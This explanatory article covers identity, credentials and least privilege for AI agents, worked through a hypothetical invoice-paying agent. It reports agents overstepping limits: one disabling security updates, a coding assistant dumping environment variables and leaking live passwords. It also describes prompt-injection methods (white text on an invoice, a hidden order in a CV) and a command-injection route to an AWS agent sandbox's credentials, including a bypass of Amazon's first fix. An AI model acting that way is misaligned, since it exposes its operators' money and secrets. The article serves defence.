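# Securing the accounts, privileges and connections of AI agents

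## How an AI agent gets access to other systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any operation a developer makes available to the model, such as a web search, a database query, a command on a computer or a payment. People use agents to write software, answer customers, sort email and move money. Most of this work requires access to outside systems, which an agent gets much as an employee or an ordinary program does, with an account, some proof that it may use the account, and a network connection. Securing an agent is therefore largely ordinary computer security, but it is harder because nobody can list beforehand everything the agent will try to do.

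A hypothetical firm uses an agent to pay its invoices. The firm receives 400 invoices a month, none above 10,000 euros, and pays them from a bank account holding 6 million euros. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, compares it with the firm's purchase records and sends a payment order to the bank. To get started quickly, the firm runs the agent on a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. The firm's other finance programs already share this service account, which can pay any amount to anyone.

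### The path of one tool call

A language model produces output and does nothing else. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model emits a structured request and other software runs the operation. That request is a tool call. To get one, the firm's software first sends the model the task, the text of an invoice and a description of each tool with the inputs it takes. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, the call that comes back carries an identifier, the name of a tool and the input for it. For a payment, the core of it might look like this:

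```
{
  "id": "call_0417",
  "name": "make_payment",
  "input": {
    "payee_account": "supplier's account number",
    "amount_eur": 4200,
    "reference": "invoice 2231"
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet. The firm's software picks out the name and the input and runs the code a developer wrote for `make_payment`. That code opens a connection to the bank, normally using TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections and proves the server's identity. The code then sends the payment order with a credential, a secret or cryptographic proof that shows who is calling. Credentials include passwords, keys and certificates, as well as tokens, which an issuer grants for a limited time and with stated permissions.

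The model never needs to hold the credential. It receives the tool's description and result, but not the code that runs the tool. A careless choice of tools can still expose the credential. If the agent can also run commands on the firm's server, and the bank key is stored in a file there, one more tool call can print the key into the text the model is working on.

The bank's service checks the credential, finds the account it belongs to, checks whether that account may make this payment, and makes the payment if so. It returns a confirmation, which the firm's software passes to the model as the result of the tool call. The model then either finishes or requests another tool, in which case the software repeats the process. If the service refuses a request, it returns an error message, which the software also passes to the model. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will retry an invalid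 request two or three times with corrections before giving up, so an error often leads to another attempt.

The firm's own software thus sits between the model and the bank, and it can inspect or block a payment before sending it. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the firm's software receives the response. The firm can choose whether to enable such a tool, but it ordinarily cannot inspect each call before it runs.

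The bank receives only a valid credential, an account number and an amount. It does not receive the invoice, the firm's instructions to the agent, or whatever text led the model to choose this payment, so it can base its decision only on the account's privileges. A privilege is permission to perform a given operation on a given resource.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

The bank separately checks who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorisation). Saltzer and Schroeder already drew this distinction in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the authorisations, which also makes it "the unit of accountability". They also distinguished between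 kinds of access, so permission to read something does not include permission to write to it. An agent that only had to report which invoices were still open would need permission only to read the bank statement.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines a "protection group" as a principal that several individuals may use. The firm's shared service account is one of these, with programs in place of people. Authentication works as designed: the bank correctly verifies that an order comes from the finance account, but it cannot tell whether the invoice agent, another program or a thief with a copy of the key sent it. Authorisation also works, but because the account may pay anyone any amount, the check blocks a payment only when there isn't enough money left.

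Giving the agent its own account and short-lived credentials would fix much of the first problem, but it wouldn't help with the second if the new account could still pay anyone.

### Least privilege

The 1975 paper addresses the second problem with the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the journal page with this rule for a university course in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, though people often present it as a defence against attackers. They added that it reduces the ways in which privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses less likely, and that it leaves fewer programs to audit after a suspected misuse.

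The invoice agent needs to make payments of up to 10,000 euros to the firm's suppliers, but its account allows a single payment of 6 million euros to someone who isn't a supplier. The agent has this unneeded access because the firm reused an account that was already working.

The rule works only if somebody can say what the job needs. That is fairly easy for an agent that pays invoices, but much harder for one that takes whatever request its user types next.

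### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but a program can stay within that limit and still act for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name with a story that Hardy called nearly true. Around 1977, the computing company Tymshare ran a compiler, a program that translates code, for its customers. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

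The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the customer did not. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who had started it, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. This makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in its home directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep a list of them up to date. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's answer was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable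 ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. Under that design, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a customer with no right to the billing file cannot pass it as the output file.

He also observed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when first written and became wrong later, when the staff gave the compiler wider permissions. Similarly, `make_payment` can do limited harm on an account that can pay only known suppliers, but on the shared account the same code can pay out all the money in the bank.

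The invoice agent is this kind of deputy. The firm authorizes it to pay, but it takes the payment details from a document that an outsider wrote. This is legitimate, since an invoice has to specify an account and an amount, just as Tymshare's customers had to specify a file.

### How an agent differs from a scheduled script

Many firms already pay invoices with a script that runs every night, reads a table of approved invoices and sends the payment orders. Such a script can be a confused deputy too. If someone puts a false account number in the table, the money goes to the wrong place. But a developer can read the script and list every operation it can perform. The script treats the false number only as an account number, so the number cannot make it search the mailbox or pay an invoice that is not in the table.

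An AI agent doesn't come with a fixed list of the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a phone app, whose developer declares the permissions it needs and whose code an analyst can check against them. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect composes a new one for each task. The privileges it needs also change from one request to the next. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs access to that one issue and permission to write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Clearing the agent's memory and working out its privileges again would be safe, according to the paper, but the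 agent would lose what it had learned so far.

The firm also cannot rely on the model to enforce access limits, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that acts as gatekeeper and correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time. An attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%, so the 99% rate offers much less protection against attacks than against random mistakes.

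Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. An invoice might carry a line in white type on a white page saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must settle an overdue balance of 85,000 euros today. A script would ignore the line or fail to parse it, but an agent may pay the money. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides an order to approve the application in a CV that a model is scoring.

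The title of the post refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never executes the data. David C argues that current language models allow no equivalent, because a model predicts the next text from all the text so far, with no internal marker separating instructions from data. Filters, special training and labels around outside text make an attack harder, but in his view they do not remove the risk, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks the problem may well never have a complete fix. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly think that provable defences on top of a probabilistic model may be impossible.

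Training a model to ignore all instructions in what it reads would stop agents from doing much of what they are meant to do. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and an agent summarising an issue may rightly follow a link to a second issue on which the first depends. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that whether a change of plan is helpful or hostile depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They add that today's agents have trouble telling where an instruction came from.

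David C suggests planning on the assumption that prompt injection can do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. On the shared account, that means anyone who can email the firm an invoice might be able to pay anyone any amount. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule works well for an agent that summarises strangers' emails. Applied strictly, it would stop the invoice agent from working, because the agent's job is to make payments based on what suppliers send, and suppliers have no right to move the firm's money. Agents of this kind need a check outside the model that compares the payment with records the supplier cannot write to.

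### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced joint government guidance on the same concerns, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies come from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

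The agencies sort the risks into five kinds:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its work requires, or when someone else takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets the agent up, for instance when the system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that do something their developers did not intend, such as one that turns off security updates because its goal is to keep a server running without interruption.
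- Structural risks come from the links among agents, tools and data, through which one fault can spread.
- Accountability risks are those of not being able to reconstruct which component made a decision, and why.

Their scenario for privilege risk is similar to the invoice agent example. An organisation uses an agent to approve procurement and correspond with vendors. For convenience, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when the agent is first deployed. Other agents come to rely on this agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name.

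The agencies call this a confused deputy. The label fits when the attacker sends carefully worded requests that the agent carries out. Taking over a tool and inheriting its access is closer to theft. The guidance gives a clearer example of Hardy's problem under behaviour risks, where an insider asks an agent that installs software patches to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, although the insider does not.

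ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and that they use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent on its shared account doesn't meet the first recommendation, and any payments agent would have some difficulty meeting the second. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures for how often such failures happen or how much their recommendations reduce them, so the guidance is best read as the considered judgement of people who defend government networks.

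### Four ways it goes wrong

The five kinds of risk describe where a weakness comes from. For choosing defences, it helps to know who or what decided on the harmful action, and at which point on the path of the tool call. For the invoice agent there are four possibilities. In each, the bank receives an order with a valid credential, and the firm can lose at most the same 6 million on the shared account.

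An attacker who steals a credential no longer needs the agent. They copy the bank key from a file, a log or another program that shares it, and send payment orders directly. Instructions to the model and checks in the firm's software can't stop these orders, because the orders pass through neither. The Five Eyes agencies warn that theft becomes possible when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly, and the firm has done at least one of these. The NCSC addressed credentials again in interim advice of 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to count keys, delegated permissions and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius, meaning everything that can be harmed if one account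 or component fails or is taken over.

A redirected agent misuses its credential on someone else's behalf without revealing it. The white text on the invoice can redirect an agent, and so can a request from an employee who has no authority to make payments. The order still passes through the firm's software, so the firm has a chance to stop it. Replacing the credential afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker never had it.

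An agent can make payment errors without any attacker being involved. It might read 1,250.00 as 125,000, or pay an invoice twice because the first confirmation arrived late. The agencies say that language models "quite often make mistakes" and may fill gaps in their knowledge with something plausible. Screening invoices for hidden instructions will not catch these errors, since the invoices are genuine. A limit of 10,000 euros per payment would stop the misread amount but not the duplicate payment.

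The last possibility is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the messages between two parties while each appears to be connected directly to the other. The agencies say an eavesdropper can read messages, and an active attacker can alter them, replay old ones or forge new ones. On the link to the bank, an attacker might change the account number in a payment order or steal the credential for later use. The invoice agent has a second exposed link, between the firm's software and the company that runs the model. An attacker there can rewrite the tool call on its way back, and the firm's software will then send the bank a payment order that the model never produced, even if the connection to the bank is secure.

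## Giving each agent its own account and short-lived credentials

The invoice agent shares a service account with the firm's other finance programs, and they all log in to the bank with the same static key, which stays valid until someone replaces it. The firm could instead give the agent a separate account with its own static key, or give it its own identity and issue it tokens that expire within minutes. The table compares these three arrangements, assuming a thief has copied the credential but has no other access to the firm's systems.

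| | Shared account, static key | Separate account, static key | Separate identity, short-lived tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief gains | Everything any finance program can do, until someone replaces the key | Everything the invoice agent can do, until someone replaces the key | Whatever one token permits, until it expires |
| What the bank's logs show | The finance account, whichever program or person sent the order | The agent's account, for its own orders and the thief's | The agent's identity, the token behind each order and, with delegation, the person the agent acted for |
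| How the firm revokes access | It replaces the key in every program at once | It replaces the key in one program | It disables the identity, and tokens already issued soon expire |

Revoking a shared key also stops payroll and tax payments, unless someone installs the new key in every program at the same time. A firm that only suspects a theft therefore has a reason to wait, and any thief keeps access meanwhile. If the agent has its own account, the firm can cut it off on suspicion alone and delay only some invoices.

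Giving each agent its own account improves the logs, but the bank still can't distinguish the agent from a thief who has its static key. Short-lived tokens help because the issuer keeps its own record of each one, including the time of issue and the program that received it. If the bank logs an identifier for each token, the firm can compare the two records and identify a token used from an unfamiliar address.

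Many people give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common but gives no count. If the agent makes a payment with an employee's password, the bank's log attributes it to the employee, who may never have seen it. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health records, where an organisation may have to prove afterwards who did what. Developers who run an agent on their own computer under their own login create the same problem, since the agent can impersonate them and use all their access. NIST wants organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates them.

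### Issuing an identity without a stored password

An agent has to prove its identity before it receives a short-lived token. If it does that with a password stored in a file, a thief can steal the password instead of the token. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving identities to workloads, meaning running programs such as the one that hosts the invoice agent. SPIRE is software that implements it. Instead of a stored password, they rely on the platform, meaning the machines and operating systems on which the program runs, to establish which program is asking.

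1. An administrator registers the agent on a central SPIRE server. The entry contains a name, such as `finance/invoice-agent`, and the conditions a program must meet to receive it. The conditions might specify the user account the program runs under and the exact software package it was started from.
2. Each machine runs a small helper program. (SPIRE's name for it is also "agent", but it contains no language model.) The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a signed document that the cloud provider gives each virtual machine.
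3. When the invoice agent's software starts, it asks the helper for an identity over a channel that exists only inside that machine. It sends no secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the channel and looks up that process's properties.
4. If the properties match the entry, the helper creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the server signs an identity document that contains the agent's name, the public key and an expiry time. The document is usually a certificate, which by default lasts an hour. The private key stays on the machine.
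5. About halfway through the document's life, the helper obtains a new one with a new key pair and passes it to the software. Nobody has to remember to do it.

To revoke the identity, the administrator deletes the entry. The server stops signing, and the last document expires within the hour.

These checks establish which program is running, but not what the model inside it is doing. An invoice agent that has just read a planted instruction still passes them all. If a firm hosts twenty agents in one program, they all share one identity unless the firm separates them into workloads that the platform can tell apart.

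### OAuth tokens and acting for a named person

The identity document shows who the agent is, but the bank also needs to know what the agent may do. Many online services handle this with OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with stated permissions. An authorisation server, which the bank might run itself, issues the tokens, and the payment service accepts them. The agent's software proves its identity to the authorisation server and requests specific permissions at a particular service. The server compares the request with what an administrator has allowed this agent, then returns a signed token or rejects the request.

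Suppose Marta Klein, who runs the firm's accounts department, starts the day's payments. The contents of the agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "bank-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "sub": "marta.klein",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796120100
}
```

The `aud` field, short for audience, names the only service that should accept the token. If the agent has another token for the firm's email service, a thief who steals it cannot use it at the bank. The `scope` field lists the token's permissions, which here allow the agent to create payments but not to read statements. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 900 seconds apart, so the token lasts 15 minutes.

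The `sub` and `act` fields record that the invoice agent is acting for Klein. They come from token exchange, an extension to OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020. The agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, one that Klein received when she logged in and one that identifies the agent. The server checks both tokens and confirms that this agent may act for her, then issues a new token that names Klein and the agent. The bank can then log the payment under both names.

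Token exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Klein. The bank then can't tell from its log which payments the agent made, just as if she had given the agent her password. A firm that wants that information has to request delegation specifically.

Delegation becomes harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. Each further token exchange can nest the previous actor inside the new token, so an auditor can trace the chain, but under the token exchange standard, services are to base access decisions only on the person and the current actor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, argues that in a well-built system authority should only shrink as it moves down the chain. Token exchange allows a server to issue narrower permissions at each step but does not require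 it. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to carry the original context along the whole chain.

Surapani and colleagues also point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. Klein's token shows that she let the agent create payments, but not whether she would have wanted 85,000 euros to go to the account number in white text.

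### How long a stolen credential works

If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any moment in its lifetime, the stolen copy stays valid for half that lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a key that the firm replaces every 90 days and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token, which is 8,640 times shorter.

That comparison assumes that nobody notices the theft. If the firm notices after a time D, shorter than L, and revokes the key at once, the thief can use it for D − D²/(2L) on average. The small deduction accounts for keys that would have expired before the firm noticed. With detection after one day, the thief can use the 90-day key for about 23.9 hours on average, which is only about 190 times as long as the token's 7.5 minutes. Most of the advantage of short-lived tokens therefore comes from thefts that go unnoticed for a long time.

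Short lifetimes help most with credentials that turn up in old files. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If someone finds yesterday's log, any 15-minute tokens in it will have expired, but a 90-day key in it has about a 99% chance of still working.

A prepared thief needs far less than 7.5 minutes. A program can send a payment order in under a second, and under the shared account's terms one order could move all 6 million euros. A credential's short life limits how long a thief can look around, copy data or resell the access, but not the size of a single payment.

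OAuth can also undo the benefit of short-lived tokens. Many authorisation servers issue a refresh token too, which lets a program get new tokens without another login. Refresh tokens may last for months, and an unprotected one is nearly as useful to a thief as a static key.

Expiry also has drawbacks for the firm. An agent that runs for 24 hours on 15-minute tokens needs at least 96 of them, and if the authorisation server fails, the agent stops within 15 minutes. Revoking a token may not end access immediately. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

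### When the thief controls the workload

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief has access only if the thief has nothing more than a copy of the credential. A thief who can run commands inside the agent's workload can request new tokens just as the agent does, and the platform will correctly identify the workload and issue them. The thief can keep doing this for as long as they can run commands there, however soon each token expires.

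Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security vendor BeyondTrust, found a way to get an agent's credentials in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents on Amazon's cloud. The weakness was in a function that adds software packages to the sandbox, a closed-off environment where an agent runs code (Smith, 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials*). The function put the package name into a command line. It rejected names with any of five risky characters but allowed line breaks, so an attacker could add a line break and a command after a name such as "pandas", and the sandbox would run that command too. If the customer had given the sandbox a role, Amazon's term for an identity with permissions, the command could fetch the role's temporary credentials.

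Amazon released a stricter check in April 2026. Garcia got past it by putting a command inside the square brackets that package names may contain. In July, Amazon changed the function so that the system treats the whole name as plain text. BeyondTrust sells access-control products, so it has an interest in such findings, but Amazon fixed both flaws. Smith describes what an attacker could have done and does not report a theft from a customer.

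The credentials in this case were already short-lived, but that would not have helped much because an attacker could use the same trick to fetch the next set. A better precaution is to run code the model writes in a workload with no role, and keep the bank identity in a separate one. Binding a token to a private key stops an attacker who copies only the token, but not one who can use the key on the agent's machine.

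### Keeping the credential away from the model

Some services accept only a static key, which the firm has to store somewhere. It can use a credential broker, a separate program that stores the key and adds it to a request after the request leaves the agent. SACR's *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms*, an analyst report hosted by the vendor Astrix, presents central brokers as a replacement for secrets embedded in agents.

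1. The `make_payment` code sends the order to the broker without any bank credential. It identifies itself with the agent's own identity document.
2. The broker checks the document and looks up whether this agent may use the bank key.
3. The broker adds the key, opens its own TLS connection to the bank and sends the order.
4. The bank replies to the broker, which passes the result back without the key.

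The bank key never enters the text the model works on or the machine where the agent runs. A planted instruction that makes the agent print every file and setting it can reach therefore won't expose the key. The firm can also replace the key in one place without changing the agent.

A carelessly designed broker can still leak the credential. If the agent chooses the destination, an attacker can get it to send a request to the attacker's server, and the broker will attach the credential. The broker therefore needs a fixed destination for each credential. It should also remove the credential from replies, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. The broker is also a valuable target because it holds the credentials of many agents.

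A redirected agent can still do anything the broker will forward. If white text on an invoice leads the agent to order a payment to a new account, the broker adds a valid key to the order and becomes a confused deputy too. But the attacker can no longer act without the agent, and each payment has to pass through the broker, where the firm can record it, refuse it or shut off the route.

Project Navi LLC, a company that answered NIST's call for comments on agent identity, proposed a design for software-development agents that builds on this separation. The design treats the agent as untrusted and puts it in one container, a hardened broker in a second, and a privileged program that carries out the work in a third. It also includes a step in which a person gives informed consent. The protection depends on the broker's rules, because a broker that forwards every well-formed request would keep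 the key safe but still let the agent misspend money.

### Leaks and forgotten accounts

The attackers in one of the larger thefts of 2025 used stolen OAuth tokens for Drift, a chat agent made by Salesloft. Drift talks to visitors on business websites and connects to the Salesforce accounts where its customers keep their sales records. Google's threat intelligence group reported on 26 August 2025 that the attackers exported data from many of these accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They searched the data for more passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. The attackers had at least ten days even though Drift used OAuth, so using OAuth does not by itself guarantee a short exposure.

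An agent can also expose credentials without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported on 22 November 2026 that a coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The story appears to draw on the security vendor NordLayer, whose AI Scout product the outlet lists among its topics. It also relies in part on the assistant's account of what it did, which is weak evidence unless logs support it. The mechanism is ordinary, though, because the assistant needed one setting and the secrets were stored in the same place. A broker would have kept them elsewhere.

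Agents that nobody uses any more are a quieter problem. Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks for its *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, gives the main figures:

- About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. They kept their credentials and connections.
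- About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start on an unsigned web request from outside the organisation. The agent cannot verify who sent such a request, and in some cases anyone who knew the address could start it.
- 19% of the agents had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired.

The 60-day figure probably overstates the problem, because some agents run only once a quarter. The 180-day figure avoids that objection and is still close to half. Arrakis's customers may not resemble other companies, and the firm benefits from alarming numbers, so the percentages are a rough indication at best. Its chief executive, Tal Baron, says the pattern arises because in most companies "nobody owns" the agent, so nobody removes anything when people stop using it.

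Pogorelec also describes agents that could pass a task to a second agent running under its own credentials. The first agent then gets results it had no permission to obtain itself, even though no permissions were transferred. A review of the first agent's account wouldn't reveal this access, and neither would a token that names only the second agent.

Short-lived tokens do little to stop forgotten agents from keeping their access. If the workload is still running, SPIRE will keep renewing its identity every half hour for years, even if nobody needs the agent anymore. The firm needs a named owner for each agent and an end date on the registration itself, so that access stops unless someone asks to keep it.

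### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST proposed to work on these problems in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The concept paper asked for comments between 5 February and 2 April. It proposed no new standard for agents and listed six existing ones that the project might use:

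- Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and call outside tools. It uses OAuth to authorise their access.
- OAuth 2.0, with its extensions and the draft version 2.1, covers the issue and protection of tokens.
- OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and adds identity tokens, which tell a service who has logged in.
- SPIFFE and SPIRE identify the workload in which an agent runs.
- System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across systems. It neither authenticates nor authorises anyone, but it could help with forgotten agents.
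- Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) describes who may do what as a graph of users, objects and their attributes, and can change the rules in response to events.

These standards cover most of the steps in this section but leave open the questions in the paper. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must contain, and whether that identity should persist or change with each task. They asked how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to a person who approves that action. They also asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

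In its response to the question about duration, the company SpruceID proposed a lasting identity tied to the organisation that owns the agent, and short-lived permissions that the organisation issues for each task. This lets auditors follow one name over the years while access changes daily, and it fits the combination of SPIFFE and OAuth well. The proposal leaves open who decides which permissions a task needs.

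The paper limited the project to agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It left agents from untrusted outside sources, which are likely to be harder to handle, for a possible later stage. For example, a shop that receives an order from a customer's agent did not issue the agent's identity, and if the customer gave the agent their password, the shop may not know that an agent placed the order. NIST reported in August that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, was in the early stages of looking at ways to tie an agent's credential to its user.

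The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST based its August post partly on those responses. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The plans in the concept paper included using NIST's guidance on this subject. The guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

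By mid-November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The NCCoE was still asking for comments, with no deadline, and had not yet produced the guide with worked examples that the concept paper named as the project's final product.

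## How much privilege a task needs, how much agents get and what they use

An agent can have its own account and a fresh token every 15 minutes and still hold far more privilege than its work needs. Three sets of privileges help to measure the gap. Each privilege is one operation on one resource, together with any limits on it.

- N is what the task needs. Without these privileges the agent cannot finish.
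- G is the grant, meaning everything the agent's accounts, tokens and tools allow it to do.
- U is what the agent uses while it works.

Excess privilege is G minus N, the part of the grant that the task does not need. The blast radius is the worst harm that anyone in control of the agent or its credentials could do, and it depends only on G.

The privileges an agent uses (U) always fall within those it is granted (G), but they can be more or less than the task needs (N). An agent that opens 300 emails to find one invoice uses more than it needs. An agent that needs permission to cancel mistaken payments uses less than it needs in a month when it makes no mistakes.

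In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) include in G every operation an agent can bring about, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach, so G is easy to undercount. If the invoice agent can run commands on a server where someone has stored the bank key, G includes everything that key permits, even if the agent has no payment tool.

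The invoice agent needs to read incoming invoices, look up purchase records and pay suppliers up to 10,000 euros at a time (N). The shared account grants it privileges that include paying anyone any amount, up to the balance of 6 million euros (G). During the month, it used those privileges to make 400 ordinary payments and do the reading behind them (U). The bank statement would look the same if the account had a 10,000-euro limit, so months of correct payments are not evidence that the blast radius is small.

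### Five levels at which to cut privilege

The broadest way to reduce an agent's privilege is to shorten the list of tools the model can see. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With an older type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. The invoice agent needs three tools, to read an invoice, look up a purchase order and make a payment. It doesn't need a command line, outgoing email or a way to edit supplier records. Hiding a tool from the model reduces G only if the agent has no other way to perform the same operation.

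A task may need a tool at only one step. The invoice agent does not need `make_payment` while it is reading an invoice, which is when planted text first reaches it. The firm's software can withhold the tool until it finds a matching purchase order.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) measured how much privilege can be removed from ordinary software by restricting each step separately. GitHub runs automated scripts called workflows, which test or publish code whenever somebody changes it. A workflow is made up of jobs, and each job is made up of steps, many of them written by outside developers. Every step in a job gets all the job's permissions. In 42 jobs the researchers examined, an average of six steps per job had write access and only one needed it. Their system, which checks each step's requests as the job runs, took write access away from the other five.

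The third level is the arguments of a call. An agent can keep access to `make_payment` but do much less with it if the payee must be on the firm's supplier list, each payment is limited to 10,000 euros and the day's total is limited to 50,000 euros.

An agent's privilege also depends on how much data each tool returns. The purchase lookup can return only the order that an invoice cites, or the whole ledger. Limits on payments don't protect the ledger, and an attacker who has redirected the agent might want it for every supplier's prices and bank details. Withdrawing the permission later doesn't remove data that is already in the model's context.

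The last level is the access that a sub-agent inherits from the agent that starts it to do part of the work. The invoice agent might give each PDF to a sub-agent that extracts the account number and amount. That sub-agent needs access only to its one PDF. If it inherits all of its parent's access, the component most exposed to outsiders' text can also make payments. If four sub-agents each inherit a 50,000-euro daily limit, they can pay out 200,000 euros a day between them, so the firm has to count their payments against one total. Surapani and colleagues list such limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

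### The blast radius of the invoice agent

The largest possible loss in one day is the smallest of three amounts: the account balance, the daily limit, and the limit per payment multiplied by the number of payments the agent can make in a day.

| Limits on the account | Worst one-day loss | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000,000 euros | One payment to anyone |
| Known suppliers only, 10,000 euros a payment | 6,000,000 euros | 600 payments to suppliers |
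| The same, and 50,000 euros a day | 50,000 euros | Five payments to suppliers |

The limit on each payment gives little protection by itself, because a program making one payment a second could empty the account in ten minutes. The daily limit reduces the worst possible loss by a factor of 120, and the supplier list determines who can receive the money.

With all three limits, the planted order for 85,000 euros fails on both payee and amount. Duplicate payments still go through, and other harm remains possible too:

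- The agent can pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived. An honest supplier will return the money, but a dishonest one may have sent the false invoice.
- The loss can recur. Five days without detection cost up to 250,000 euros, and 120 days empty the account. If the limit resets at midnight, an attacker can take 100,000 euros within a few minutes, which a rolling 24-hour limit would prevent.
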